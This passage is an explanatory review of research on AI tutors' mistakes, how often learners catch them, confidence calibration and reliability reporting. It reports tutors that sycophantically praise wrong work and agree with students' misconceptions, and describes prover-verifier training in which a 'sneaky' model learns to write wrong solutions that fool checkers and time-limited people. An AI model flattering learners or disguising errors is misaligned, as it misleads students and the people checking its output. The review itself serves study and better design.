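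Before the 23 children started, a video explained that the tutor could be wrong. Afterwards, nine still said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. The tutor had made a central factual error in 199 of its replies, an average of nearly nine per child.

The pupils corrected the tutor in only 54 of their 1,216 spoken contributions, and some of those corrections were about its tone or speed. Their most common contribution was "yes". But children who are programming can catch a bad tutor by watching the program fail. One pupil complained to someone else in the room that the tutor responded with praise when told the program didn't work.

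### A tutor that agrees too readily

That pupil had encountered *sycophancy*, AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise users when it should correct them. Learners may find this especially hard to notice because the tutor's mistake matches their own.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots, one that tended to support students' wrong ideas and one that tended to correct them. Both ran on GPT-4.1. The students were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. They tried to repair two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four faults in each program, and students had 10 to 15 minutes per program.

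Students using the correcting chatbot closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5%, which is not clearly better than no improvement. Students' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, but students spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% from the correcting one.

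Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice the excessive agreement. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only things like layout, tone or depth of explanation. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Some who had noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. One student blamed a poor result with the agreeable chatbot on having asked irrelevant or uninformed questions.

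Correcting a learner doesn't always work. One student rejected the better chatbot's accurate diagnosis, then rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

Bo and colleagues instructed one chatbot to be agreeable, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary tutors behave like this. They also encouraged students to start from their own theories about what was wrong. In earlier trials, both chatbots had given similar replies to open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". The researchers found no significant difference in the two chatbots' accuracy on open questions.

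This is another reason for the statistics student to ask neutral questions, since a leading question gives an agreeable tutor something to agree with.

### Who checks, and when

The participants in the statistics experiment could have looked up every answer, but few people do that. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied what makes people check. They asked 199 adults six hard factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

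Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended largely on habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to open a website, but participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, so they evidently couldn't tell which answers needed checking.

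Some participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which added emojis and opened each answer with "Amazing question!" The warmth had no measurable effect on how often people checked, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to trust a chatbot when they are uncertain, without their noticing.

The experiment's evidence that a chatbot's warmth especially increases agreement with wrong answers is thin. The estimated increase was almost as large for right answers, and the effect across all answers could be due to chance. Warmth also didn't significantly change how many questions people got right. It may make people slightly more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, which does harm only to the extent that the chatbot is wrong. If so, a friendly AI tutor that is usually right would be less worrying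 than the experiment suggests, because the chatbot in the experiment was wrong half the time.

Opening more websites didn't lead to more accurate answers either. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict, so this isn't evidence against looking up a confidence interval in a textbook. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used more of these tools than usual. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at finding information.

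### Mistakes by human and AI tutors

Students who notice a mistake might also react differently depending on who they think made it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 programming students two text-based lessons, one with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was an AI. The same researcher wrote the replies in both lessons.

In interviews afterwards, students described five mistakes by each tutor, such as marking a right answer wrong or misunderstanding a question. A mistake lowered a student's opinion of the tutor, but students usually excused it, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in how students reacted to the two tutors. One student excused the supposed human by saying "We humans make mistakes", while another attributed the supposed AI's error to poor memory.

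Students described only ten mistakes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A person made all of them, so none were the kind of bizarre error that had put parents off a chatbot in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. The interviews also covered only mistakes students knew about, sometimes because the tutor had corrected itself or shown them a model answer. The interviews can't show whether people are quicker to spot an AI's mistakes than a human's.

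### How often real tutors are wrong

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers decided in advance when the AI would be wrong. Other researchers have counted the mistakes AI tutors make on their own. A tutor can state something false or misjudge a student's work. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of classroom chatbots, distinguishes a *missed error*, such as praising a pupil for writing 7 × 8 = 54, from a *false error*, where the chatbot marks a correct answer wrong.

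*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined the feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock exam in an introductory statistics course in Munich in January 2024. Although the model had the correct solutions, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (6.99%) contained at least one error. The researchers counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student as an error, so some of these errors were minor.

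Weaker students were more exposed to errors. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with less than 3% of the feedback on right ones. The mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks, and 13 of the 38 tasks had none. In one task, the model used the wrong table in 34 pieces of feedback, so two students who compared notes could easily have agreed on the same mistake.

Some errors were easy to spot, such as feedback that corrected a student's answer of 0.30 euros to 30 cents. Others were plausible but wrong or incomplete explanations of statistical ideas, such as what makes a variable ordinal (able to be ranked). Herklotz and colleagues worry more about these because students may absorb them without noticing. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful.

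Newer counts of AI tutors' errors differ widely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, describes a trial in five British schools in which human tutors reviewed all of the AI's messages before pupils saw them. The AI model received the maths question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) tested how often several models made factual errors when responding to mistakes in maths.

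| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4's statistics feedback with at least one error | 7.0% of 2,389 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash's spoken replies with a central factual error | 17.0% of 1,170 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Replies that missed a mistake in the child's program, out of those where there was one to discuss or the tutor wrongly saw one | 61.5% of 603 |
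| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Factual errors found in LearnLM's draft messages | 0.1% of 3,617 |
| *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* | GPT-5's maths replies with factual errors, as judged by GPT-5 itself | About 2.5 to 5% |

The LearnLM figure is probably too low, because the human tutors looked for factual errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, not in those they had approved. The GPT-5 figure may also be too low, because a model can overlook its own errors. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano did far worse in the same test, with 16 to 59% of its replies judged factually correct. A student may not know which of a company's models a cheap or free tutor uses.

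A tutor can also avoid factual errors by saying very little. About half of the replies from SocraticLM, an openly available tutoring model, were factually correct, partly because it often asked general questions instead of addressing the student's misconception.

Tests on written conversations can be a poor guide to how an AI tutor performs in a real classroom. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), an automated judge assessed replies to written tutoring conversations and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the student's mistake every time, while three other commercial models did so in 91.5 to 98.5% of cases. Yet the voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash missed most of the errors in the Scratch lessons.

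Jacobs and colleagues had also tested their tutor beforehand, with an adult describing one planted fault at a time into a studio microphone. The tutor missed the fault in only 16% of the relevant replies. In the classroom, children gave short answers and interrupted, and their microphones picked up other sounds. The classroom figure also counts some faults more than once, because a child could discuss the same unsolved problem for several turns. Even so, a tutor's maker could honestly report a good test result for a product that often fails with children.

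### Putting the two rates together

Suppose a statistics tutor gives a student 100 pieces of feedback. At the error rate from Munich, seven of them are wrong. If the student reports 15% of the errors, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, about six go unreported.

This illustration combines two studies with different students, tasks and chatbots, and nobody has observed this result in a single course. A student might also notice some of the six unreported errors, such as the confusion over 30 cents, and not bother to report them. The main danger is the errors the student believes, and the illustration can't show how many of the six those are.

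Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2024, especially on standard textbook topics, so one could object that experiments with planted errors greatly exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues planted errors relevant to what participants were learning, and the chatbot in the search experiment was wrong half the time. Students who knew that a statistics tutor was wrong that often would not keep it for long.

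The usual reply is that rarer errors give learners less reason to check, though none of these experiments varied the AI's error rate to see whether people became less careful as errors became rarer. Suppose a check takes two minutes. If 7% of answers are wrong, a student checking at random finds a mistake about every half hour. At 0.5%, finding one takes nearly seven hours, and most people would sensibly stop long before that. The argument also fits the finding that people who trust chatbots more check them less.

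A more accurate tutor doesn't necessarily mislead students more, even if the reply is right about checking. If one answer in 100 is wrong and the student misses it, one error gets through, compared with six in the illustration. The more accurate tutor could do as much damage overall only if the student asked it about six times as many questions, or if its errors were more harmful.

Students may well use an AI tutor more as they come to trust it, and its makers can probably find and fix obvious blunders more easily than plausible misconceptions. Experiments with planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how often a current tutor will mislead a student, but a better guide to what happens when it makes a plausible mistake. A student can reasonably accept most answers from an accurate tutor and check only the ideas that later lessons build on, such as the meaning of a confidence interval.

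## What an honest AI tutor can do during the lesson

A student who checks only a few of a good tutor's answers needs to know which ones to check. An AI tutor can sometimes help, because language models have some information about which of their answers are doubtful. The tutor's maker also decides how long the answers are, how the tutor words them and what it asks the student to do.

We can judge each of these choices by whether it helps learners tell right answers from wrong ones and whether an unreliable tutor could copy it without effort. A choice that takes no effort to copy may still be worth making, but a student who has just met the tutor shouldn't treat it as a sign of competence.

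### How sure the tutor is

Suppose a tutor says it is "90% sure" of 200 answers and 150 of them are right. It is right 75% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 points. Researchers measure overall calibration by averaging these gaps across all confidence levels, weighting each by its number of answers. If the same tutor also says "60% sure" 100 times and is right 60 times, its average gap is 10 points.

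*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. One way to measure it is to count how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect discrimination 100%. Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding what to check. A tutor that is right 75% of the time and always says "75% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a student find the mistakes. If a tutor instead says "99% sure" whenever it is right and "90% sure" whenever it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, but a student who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

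*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model. A developer can use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. In their first experiment, 122 Americans read questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from school and professional exams or from trivia quizzes. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

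The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of right-wrong pairs. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer in 59 to 60% of pairs, slightly better than guessing. Participants also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The models were right only 50 to 63% of the time because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. People might overestimate a more accurate tutor by less.

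A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People believed the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare answers, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

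Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better, though still less well than the model's own scores did. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and nobody in the experiment used an AI that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

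Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions, and they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't improve their choices, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. A statistics student who consults a textbook is in a stronger position.

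### Doubt has to be selective

The easiest way for an AI tutor to express doubt is to do it every time. In their 2026 follow-up to the planted-error experiment, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that always sounded unsure. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. They concluded that the warnings need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need something else to keep them engaged.

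If a tutor says "I'm not sure" with every answer, right or wrong, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help a student decide which answers to check. It can make the student warier of everything the tutor says, which prevents some mistakes but probably also leads the student to ignore some good advice.

In an invented example, a tutor gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and expresses doubt about eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. It is therefore eight times as likely to express doubt about a wrong answer as about a right one. A student who spends two minutes checking each of the 17 doubtful answers finds eight of the ten mistakes in 34 minutes. If the tutor sounded unsure about every answer, 17 random checks would find fewer than two mistakes on average, and checking all 100 answers would take more than three hours.

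How a tutor words its doubt may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while impersonal statements of uncertainty were less effective. Saying which part is doubtful should also help. For example, a tutor might be certain of the formula for a confidence interval but unsure whether the student's data meet its conditions.

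An unreliable tutor can easily imitate an honest tutor's selective doubt by expressing doubt about its answers at random. A new student can't tell the difference without checking some confident answers as well as some doubtful ones.

In the same follow-up, Li and colleagues found that learners using a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, though they didn't turn to other resources more often. A flaw in an argument may be easier to see when there is less text around it. A bad tutor can be brief as easily as a good one, so brevity isn't evidence of competence, but it does remove the undeserved trust that length brings. The tutor's maker should cut repetition and background before cutting the steps a student needs to check the result.

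### Learning to correct for an overconfident tutor

A student who uses the same tutor for months might learn to discount its confidence, as people do with a boastful friend. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well over the 50 rounds only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

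The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but it stated its confidence differently in each:

| AI's stated confidence | Typical level when right / when wrong | Participants' correct judgments, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

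People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, and eventually did as well as people using the standard version. According to a model fitted to the results, people initially assumed that an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time.

Participants had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% were still judging correctly no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence instead of treating high confidence as a sign of error. A tutor's confidence could conceivably mislead in the same way on a single topic, for example if the tutor is most certain about a popular misconception.

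Learning was unusually easy in the experiment because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly, and participants were told the truth within seconds every time. A student who asks what a confidence interval means isn't told whether the tutor's answer is right. A tutor could give students some of this practice by stating its confidence on textbook exercises before revealing the book's solutions, although it may do better on familiar exercises than on the student's own questions.

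Showing how confident an AI is can also discourage people from checking its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 Americans answer eight hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants could check its answers by opening its links or searching the web. One group saw no confidence information, while the others saw the AI's uncertainty as a single score, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words.

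The displays didn't make people more accurate, since all four groups got between 62% and 66% right. People who saw a score for each step searched the web less and opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores. They may have felt that the scores made checking unnecessary. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, and those who saw no scores agreed 67% of the time.

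These results are a weak argument against stating confidence, because the scores came from a small, older model and the researchers had not selected them for quality. They point out that such models often remain overconfident when wrong. Tutor designers should still take the drop in checking seriously. A tutor that says "I'm less sure about this step" should immediately tell the student where to look it up.

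### Steps that a learner can check

A tutor can also help by writing solutions in steps small enough for the student to check. An unreliable tutor can copy the numbered lines and tidy conclusion, but it can't easily write a wrong solution in which every step passes a check.

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its steps harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found this at OpenAI with primary school maths problems, and looked for a way to train models to write solutions that weaker readers can check. They used a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, which judges them. Training alternates between the two:

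1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

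The aim is a pair of models, a helpful prover and a verifier. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts (*completeness*), and the verifier should reject wrong solutions, even those a prover wrote to deceive it (*soundness*). Real models can only approximate this.

The effects of the training carried over to people. As it went on, human judges working under time limits became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, whose mistakes grew subtler. The same method can therefore produce clear teaching or well-disguised errors, so a student can't take clarity as proof that an explanation is correct.

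Training for checkable solutions also reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for checkability solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. A tutor that explains its wrong answers more clearly may be no better overall if it also gives more of them.

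Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model learns to solve the problems, and a second learns to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. In their tests, 57.0% of the solver's answers were right before rewriting and 56.9% after. A model trained by their version of the earlier method got only 22.3% right, though they note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may have held it back.

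The study used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriter also keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong. During training, it lost reward for making wrong solutions unusually convincing, but in a lesson nobody tells it which solutions are wrong, so some wrong solutions will look tidy.

*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to train models to check proofs written in plain language. It pairs each step of a proof with a formal version, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects, and uses the results as training data. The trained models can then check proofs without Lean. The training improved checkers of every size tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The maker of a maths tutor could run such a checker on each solution before the student sees it, though it would be less help with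 an essay or a historical explanation.

Outside mathematics, an exact passage from a source is the nearest equivalent to a checkable step. Citations can raise trust even when nobody opens them, so the tutor should quote the sentence it relies on and say where to find it. An unreliable tutor can invent a passage, but it risks a student looking for the passage and not finding it. In the medical experiment, broken links made some participants realise that the AI was fallible.

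### Asking for an attempt first

A tutor that asks for the student's own answer before helping gives the student something to compare its help against. Pupils who could do a sum themselves were better at catching a robot tutor's mistakes, and even a rough attempt may make a contradiction easier to notice. Asking first also stops students from simply collecting answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an unrestricted chatbot reduced how much maths secondary school students learned. Students using a version limited to hints avoided this harm but learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

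In their own experiment, 400 American adults practised turning descriptions of fences into equations. In one problem, a yard had 500 feet of fencing and a ten-foot gate that needed none. Everyone had to try each of the three problems before getting help. One group then saw only the correct equation, a second also got a standard explanation, and a third got the standard explanation plus an AI's comments on their mistake. The fourth group discussed each problem with an AI tutor, which asked questions until the learner reached the answer or the tutor had replied six times.

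The tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On later questions of the same kinds, these participants scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that only read explanations. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The tutored group did no better on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. They also found the session less frustrating, even though it took 13.3 minutes instead of about seven.

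The extra six minutes complicate the comparison, because the other groups might have caught up if they had spent that time on more problems. The experiment also can't show whether asking for an attempt helped, since all four groups had to make one. People who received explanations rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation did, but they didn't reliably learn more.

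Guiding students with questions is riskier when the tutor may be wrong. Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the correct equation and an explanation in advance, but a tutor with the wrong answer could lead a student to it just as patiently. The student might then trust that answer more for having worked it out. An unreliable tutor can also ask for an attempt as easily as a reliable one, so students can't judge a tutor's competence from that request.

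Too many questions can drive students away. In the British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 44.3% of the human tutors' edits to the AI's messages adjusted the pace to avoid frustrating pupils. *EduWild*, a study of teacher-made chatbots used by adult learners, found that the bots failed to follow their teachers' instructions more often than they gave incorrect content. Adding software to prevent common failures reduced them by 65% per conversation, and the largest improvements came from asking fewer questions and demanding less of learners at once. A tutor should therefore ask one question at a time and give the answer after a few failed attempts.

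### Admitting ignorance and mistakes

A tutor that says "I don't know" saves the student some checking. If the tutor in the invented example declined whenever it was doubtful, it would answer 83 questions and get only two wrong. The student would avoid eight wrong answers but also lose nine right ones. Declining makes most sense when a mistake would do harm and the student has no easy way to check. For the definition of a confidence interval, a doubtful answer with a textbook reference is more useful than no answer.

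An unreliable tutor can express doubt at random, including by saying "I don't know." A student can test for this by asking about a few real things and one that doesn't exist, such as several real statistical tests and an invented one. A tutor that admits ignorance only about the invented one has shown some ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, at least on that kind of question.

When a mistake has already reached the student, the tutor should openly identify the wrong sentence, correct it and say which of the student's later answers depended on it. If it quietly gives a different answer next time, the student has two answers and no reason to prefer either. Vu and colleagues cite research from 2003 in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make errors, but relied on it more once they had an explanation of why errors happen. That is useful if the aid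 is generally good, but if it isn't, a well-phrased apology restores more trust than the aid's accuracy justifies.

A tutor can also change a correct answer just because a student objects. A student can test for this by disputing an answer that the textbook confirms. A reliable tutor will explain why the answer stands instead of apologising and changing it.

### Warmth and titles

Some students value encouragement from an AI. One of the 27 programming students Vu and colleagues interviewed said that "nice thinking" showed they were on the right track and motivated them to continue. Others found such remarks artificial, and 11 questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. Five felt more pressure with the tutor they believed was human, which is a point in favour of a patient AI tutor.

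Praise helps students judge their answers only if the tutor doesn't praise wrong ones. In a sample conversation from Asher and colleagues, the participant's first equation for the dog yard leaves out the gate and one side of the fence, and the tutor replies that they are "off to a great start". When the participant later repeats the same equation, the tutor says they are "definitely on the right track". A student who relied on the tone would have thought the equation was nearly right both times, though this participant eventually solved the problem, and a harsher tutor might have discouraged them. The tutor can encourage the effort and still say plainly that the equation is wrong.

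Students may think a tutor is dependable even if it doesn't seem very human. In *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (2025), nine pupils rated a voice tutor 3.41 out of 7 for being like a human but 5.65 for competence and dependability, even though much of its feedback contained errors. An honest tutor would say it is an AI and not call itself a professor.

### The same question answered in two ways

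The statistics student reads that 51% of 1,000 people polled support the tax, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 54%. The student asks how many people the pollster would need to survey to halve the width of the interval.

A plain tutor might reply: "Great question! As your statistics expert, I can confirm that larger samples give narrower intervals, because random variation averages out. To halve the width, the pollster should double the sample to 2,000 people." The first two sentences make the tutor sound well informed, and the statement about larger samples is true. But the conclusion is wrong, and nothing in the reply would help a beginner notice the error.

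An improved tutor first asks for a guess and a reason. The student also says 2,000, since twice as many people should give twice the precision. The tutor replies that this is a common guess but not right, and gives the formula for the margin on each side of the estimate:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ number of people)

The tutor asks the student to try a sample size of 1,000 first, to check that the formula reproduces the published interval, and then 2,000 and 4,000. The student's calculator gives 3.1, 2.2 and 1.5 percentage points, so the pollster needs about 4,000 people. The tutor says it is sure of the formula for a simple random sample but doesn't know how this pollster chose people. It adds that the formula is in the textbook's chapter on proportions.

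This format can help the student catch a mistake that the tutor missed. If the tutor had given the right formula but still claimed that 2,000 people were enough, the student could have found the error with a calculator. If it had left out the square root, the formula would have given a margin of about 0.05 points for 1,000 people, far from the poll's 3 points. The student would still miss an error that affected both the formula and the example, so the tutor also includes a textbook reference.

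Reading the plain reply takes perhaps half a minute, while working through the improved one takes three or four minutes. In the fence experiment, discussing a problem with the tutor added about two minutes, so 20 questions would add about 40 minutes to an evening's work. The student also has to risk a wrong guess and do some arithmetic when they may be tired. For a forgotten symbol or a date, the tutor should answer briefly and name a source. The improved reply is worth the time when an idea is new to the student and they will need it again.

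## What the makers of an AI tutor should publish and let others check

A tutor that shows its working can help a student catch a single mistake, but the student still won't know how often to expect one. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checked answers, all of them correct, and few students will check that many for even one topic. A school can check enough answers to estimate the rate. If 30 pupils each ask 100 questions and somebody checks all 3,000 answers, the measured error rate will usually fall between 1.5% and 2.5% when the true rate is 2%. The company that runs the tutor could pool far more answers than any school, but it has the most to gain from a flattering result.

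### What a reliability report should contain

A useful report gives the tutor's error rate for each topic and level, with the number of answers used to calculate it. It includes who counted the errors, what they counted as an error, which version of the model they tested, and when. It also shows how often the tutor was right at each level of stated confidence and lists known failures, such as a habit of using the wrong statistical table.

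In this invented example, an auditor has checked 1,000 of a statistics tutor's answers:

| Topic | Answers checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and spread | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Probability | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Graphs | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Correlation | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Confidence intervals | 100 | 12 | 12.0% |
| All topics | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

The maker could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2%. But a student who asks 25 questions about confidence intervals should expect three wrong answers, and has a 96% chance of getting at least one. At the advertised rate, that chance would be 40%. The overall error rate also depends on what students ask. In the week before a test on confidence intervals, half of their questions might be on that topic, and the tutor would then be wrong 6.4% of the time.

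A small sample can also hide the problem. If the auditor had checked only ten answers about confidence intervals, the chance of finding no mistakes would have been 28%. Even 12 errors in 100 answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20% for the error rate, so the report should print the counts next to the percentages.

Makers often use another AI to count the errors because it is cheap. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) explains how the developers of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, correct for the AI judge's own mistakes. A simple version of such a correction is:

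true error rate = (share of answers flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real errors caught − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of a tutor's answers. People then check a sample and find that the judge catches 70% of real errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct answers. The tutor's true error rate is (0.06 − 0.04) ÷ (0.70 − 0.04), or about 3%. A judge that caught only 30% of the errors and almost never flagged correct answers would flag about 1% of the same tutor's answers, which is a third of the true error rate.

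The report should also compare the tutor's error rate with those of textbooks and older tutoring software, which, as No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* points out, are at or close to zero. A tutor that is wrong 2% of the time may still be worth using, because a textbook can't answer a student's own question, but the maker needs to make that case.

### The LearnLM audit

The British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* is a good model for part of such a report. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools that used Eedi's maths platform. When pupils in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them to chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. One of 17 experienced teachers approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM message before the pupil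 saw it.

The trial therefore produced a record of 3,617 drafts and what a teacher did with each one. The teachers approved 74.4% of them unchanged. Many edits were small, and some only removed an emoji. When the teachers reviewed the edited and rewritten drafts after the trial, they found no harmful content and five factual errors, which gives the published error rate of 0.1%.

That review left out the 2,691 drafts the teachers approved. Most of the teachers said LearnLM was most useful for letting them support several pupils at once, which may have left them less time to read each message. An outside auditor could check a random sample of 300 approved drafts.

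Pupils tutored by the supervised AI corrected their mistake 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% for those who chatted with a human tutor alone and 65.4% for those who got a pre-written hint. The supervised AI group then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the human tutor group and 56.2% for the hint group.

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, so this is a *credible interval*, and the video presenter's reading of "95%" would be correct here. If their model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range.

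These results are for an AI and a teacher working together, so they can't show how well LearnLM would teach alone. Such a combination also did better than human tutors alone in an experiment with 1,000 primary school pupils, described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Pupils whose tutors could choose from an AI's suggested replies were four percentage points more likely to master a topic than those whose tutors had no AI. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a review, concludes that even AI models trained specially for teaching may need human oversight to decide what instruction a student needs.

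Publicity can exaggerate a study's results. The LearnLM paper calls the trial "exploratory", but in a press release, Eedi's chief executive called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely provide tutoring of this quality at scale. A later Eedi post based its safety claim on "over 3,000 conversations", although the paper counted 3,617 messages. Finding no harmful content in 3,000 whole conversations would be much stronger evidence of safety.

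In *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, Brazão (2026) registered a plan for a larger British trial that will measure progress mainly with STAR Maths, a standardised test. Naming the main measure in advance makes it harder to switch later to one with better results.

### Tutors outside the test

Teachers often write their own instructions for a chatbot, so the maker's tests of the underlying model may not show how it will behave in a particular class. *EduWild* collected conversations with 217 chatbots set up by 85 educators, mostly for higher education. The researchers looked for failures in 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users.

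In 53.8% of these conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that its teacher had required. It overloaded the user with information or questions in 37.1% and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. Five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations, so these percentages depend heavily on how those five behaved.

The 10.1% is a rate per conversation, so it isn't comparable with LearnLM's rate per message. The median conversation had seven messages, perhaps four of them from the chatbot. If mistakes occur independently, a chatbot that makes mistakes in 2.6% of its replies will make at least one in 10% of four-reply conversations. A maker can therefore make the same tutor look better or worse by choosing which rate to report.

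*EduWild* also shows why a report should record the model version for each answer. Its conversations took place between February 2025 and July 2026, but the paper lists the model each chatbot was set to use when the researchers exported the data. Earlier conversations may have used a different model.

Makers also test tutors on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems or conversations for comparing models. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, found that students in tutoring benchmarks are more cooperative than most real users. They used an AI judge to score more than 9,000 conversations from nine collections. A score of +1 meant the student followed the tutor's hints and questions, and −1 meant the student ignored them and pursued their own aims.

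The four benchmarks averaged between 0.59 and 0.80, and two of them involved no real students. Two real university chatbots that were supposed to guide students averaged 0.30 and 0.36, and two that only answered questions averaged slightly below zero.

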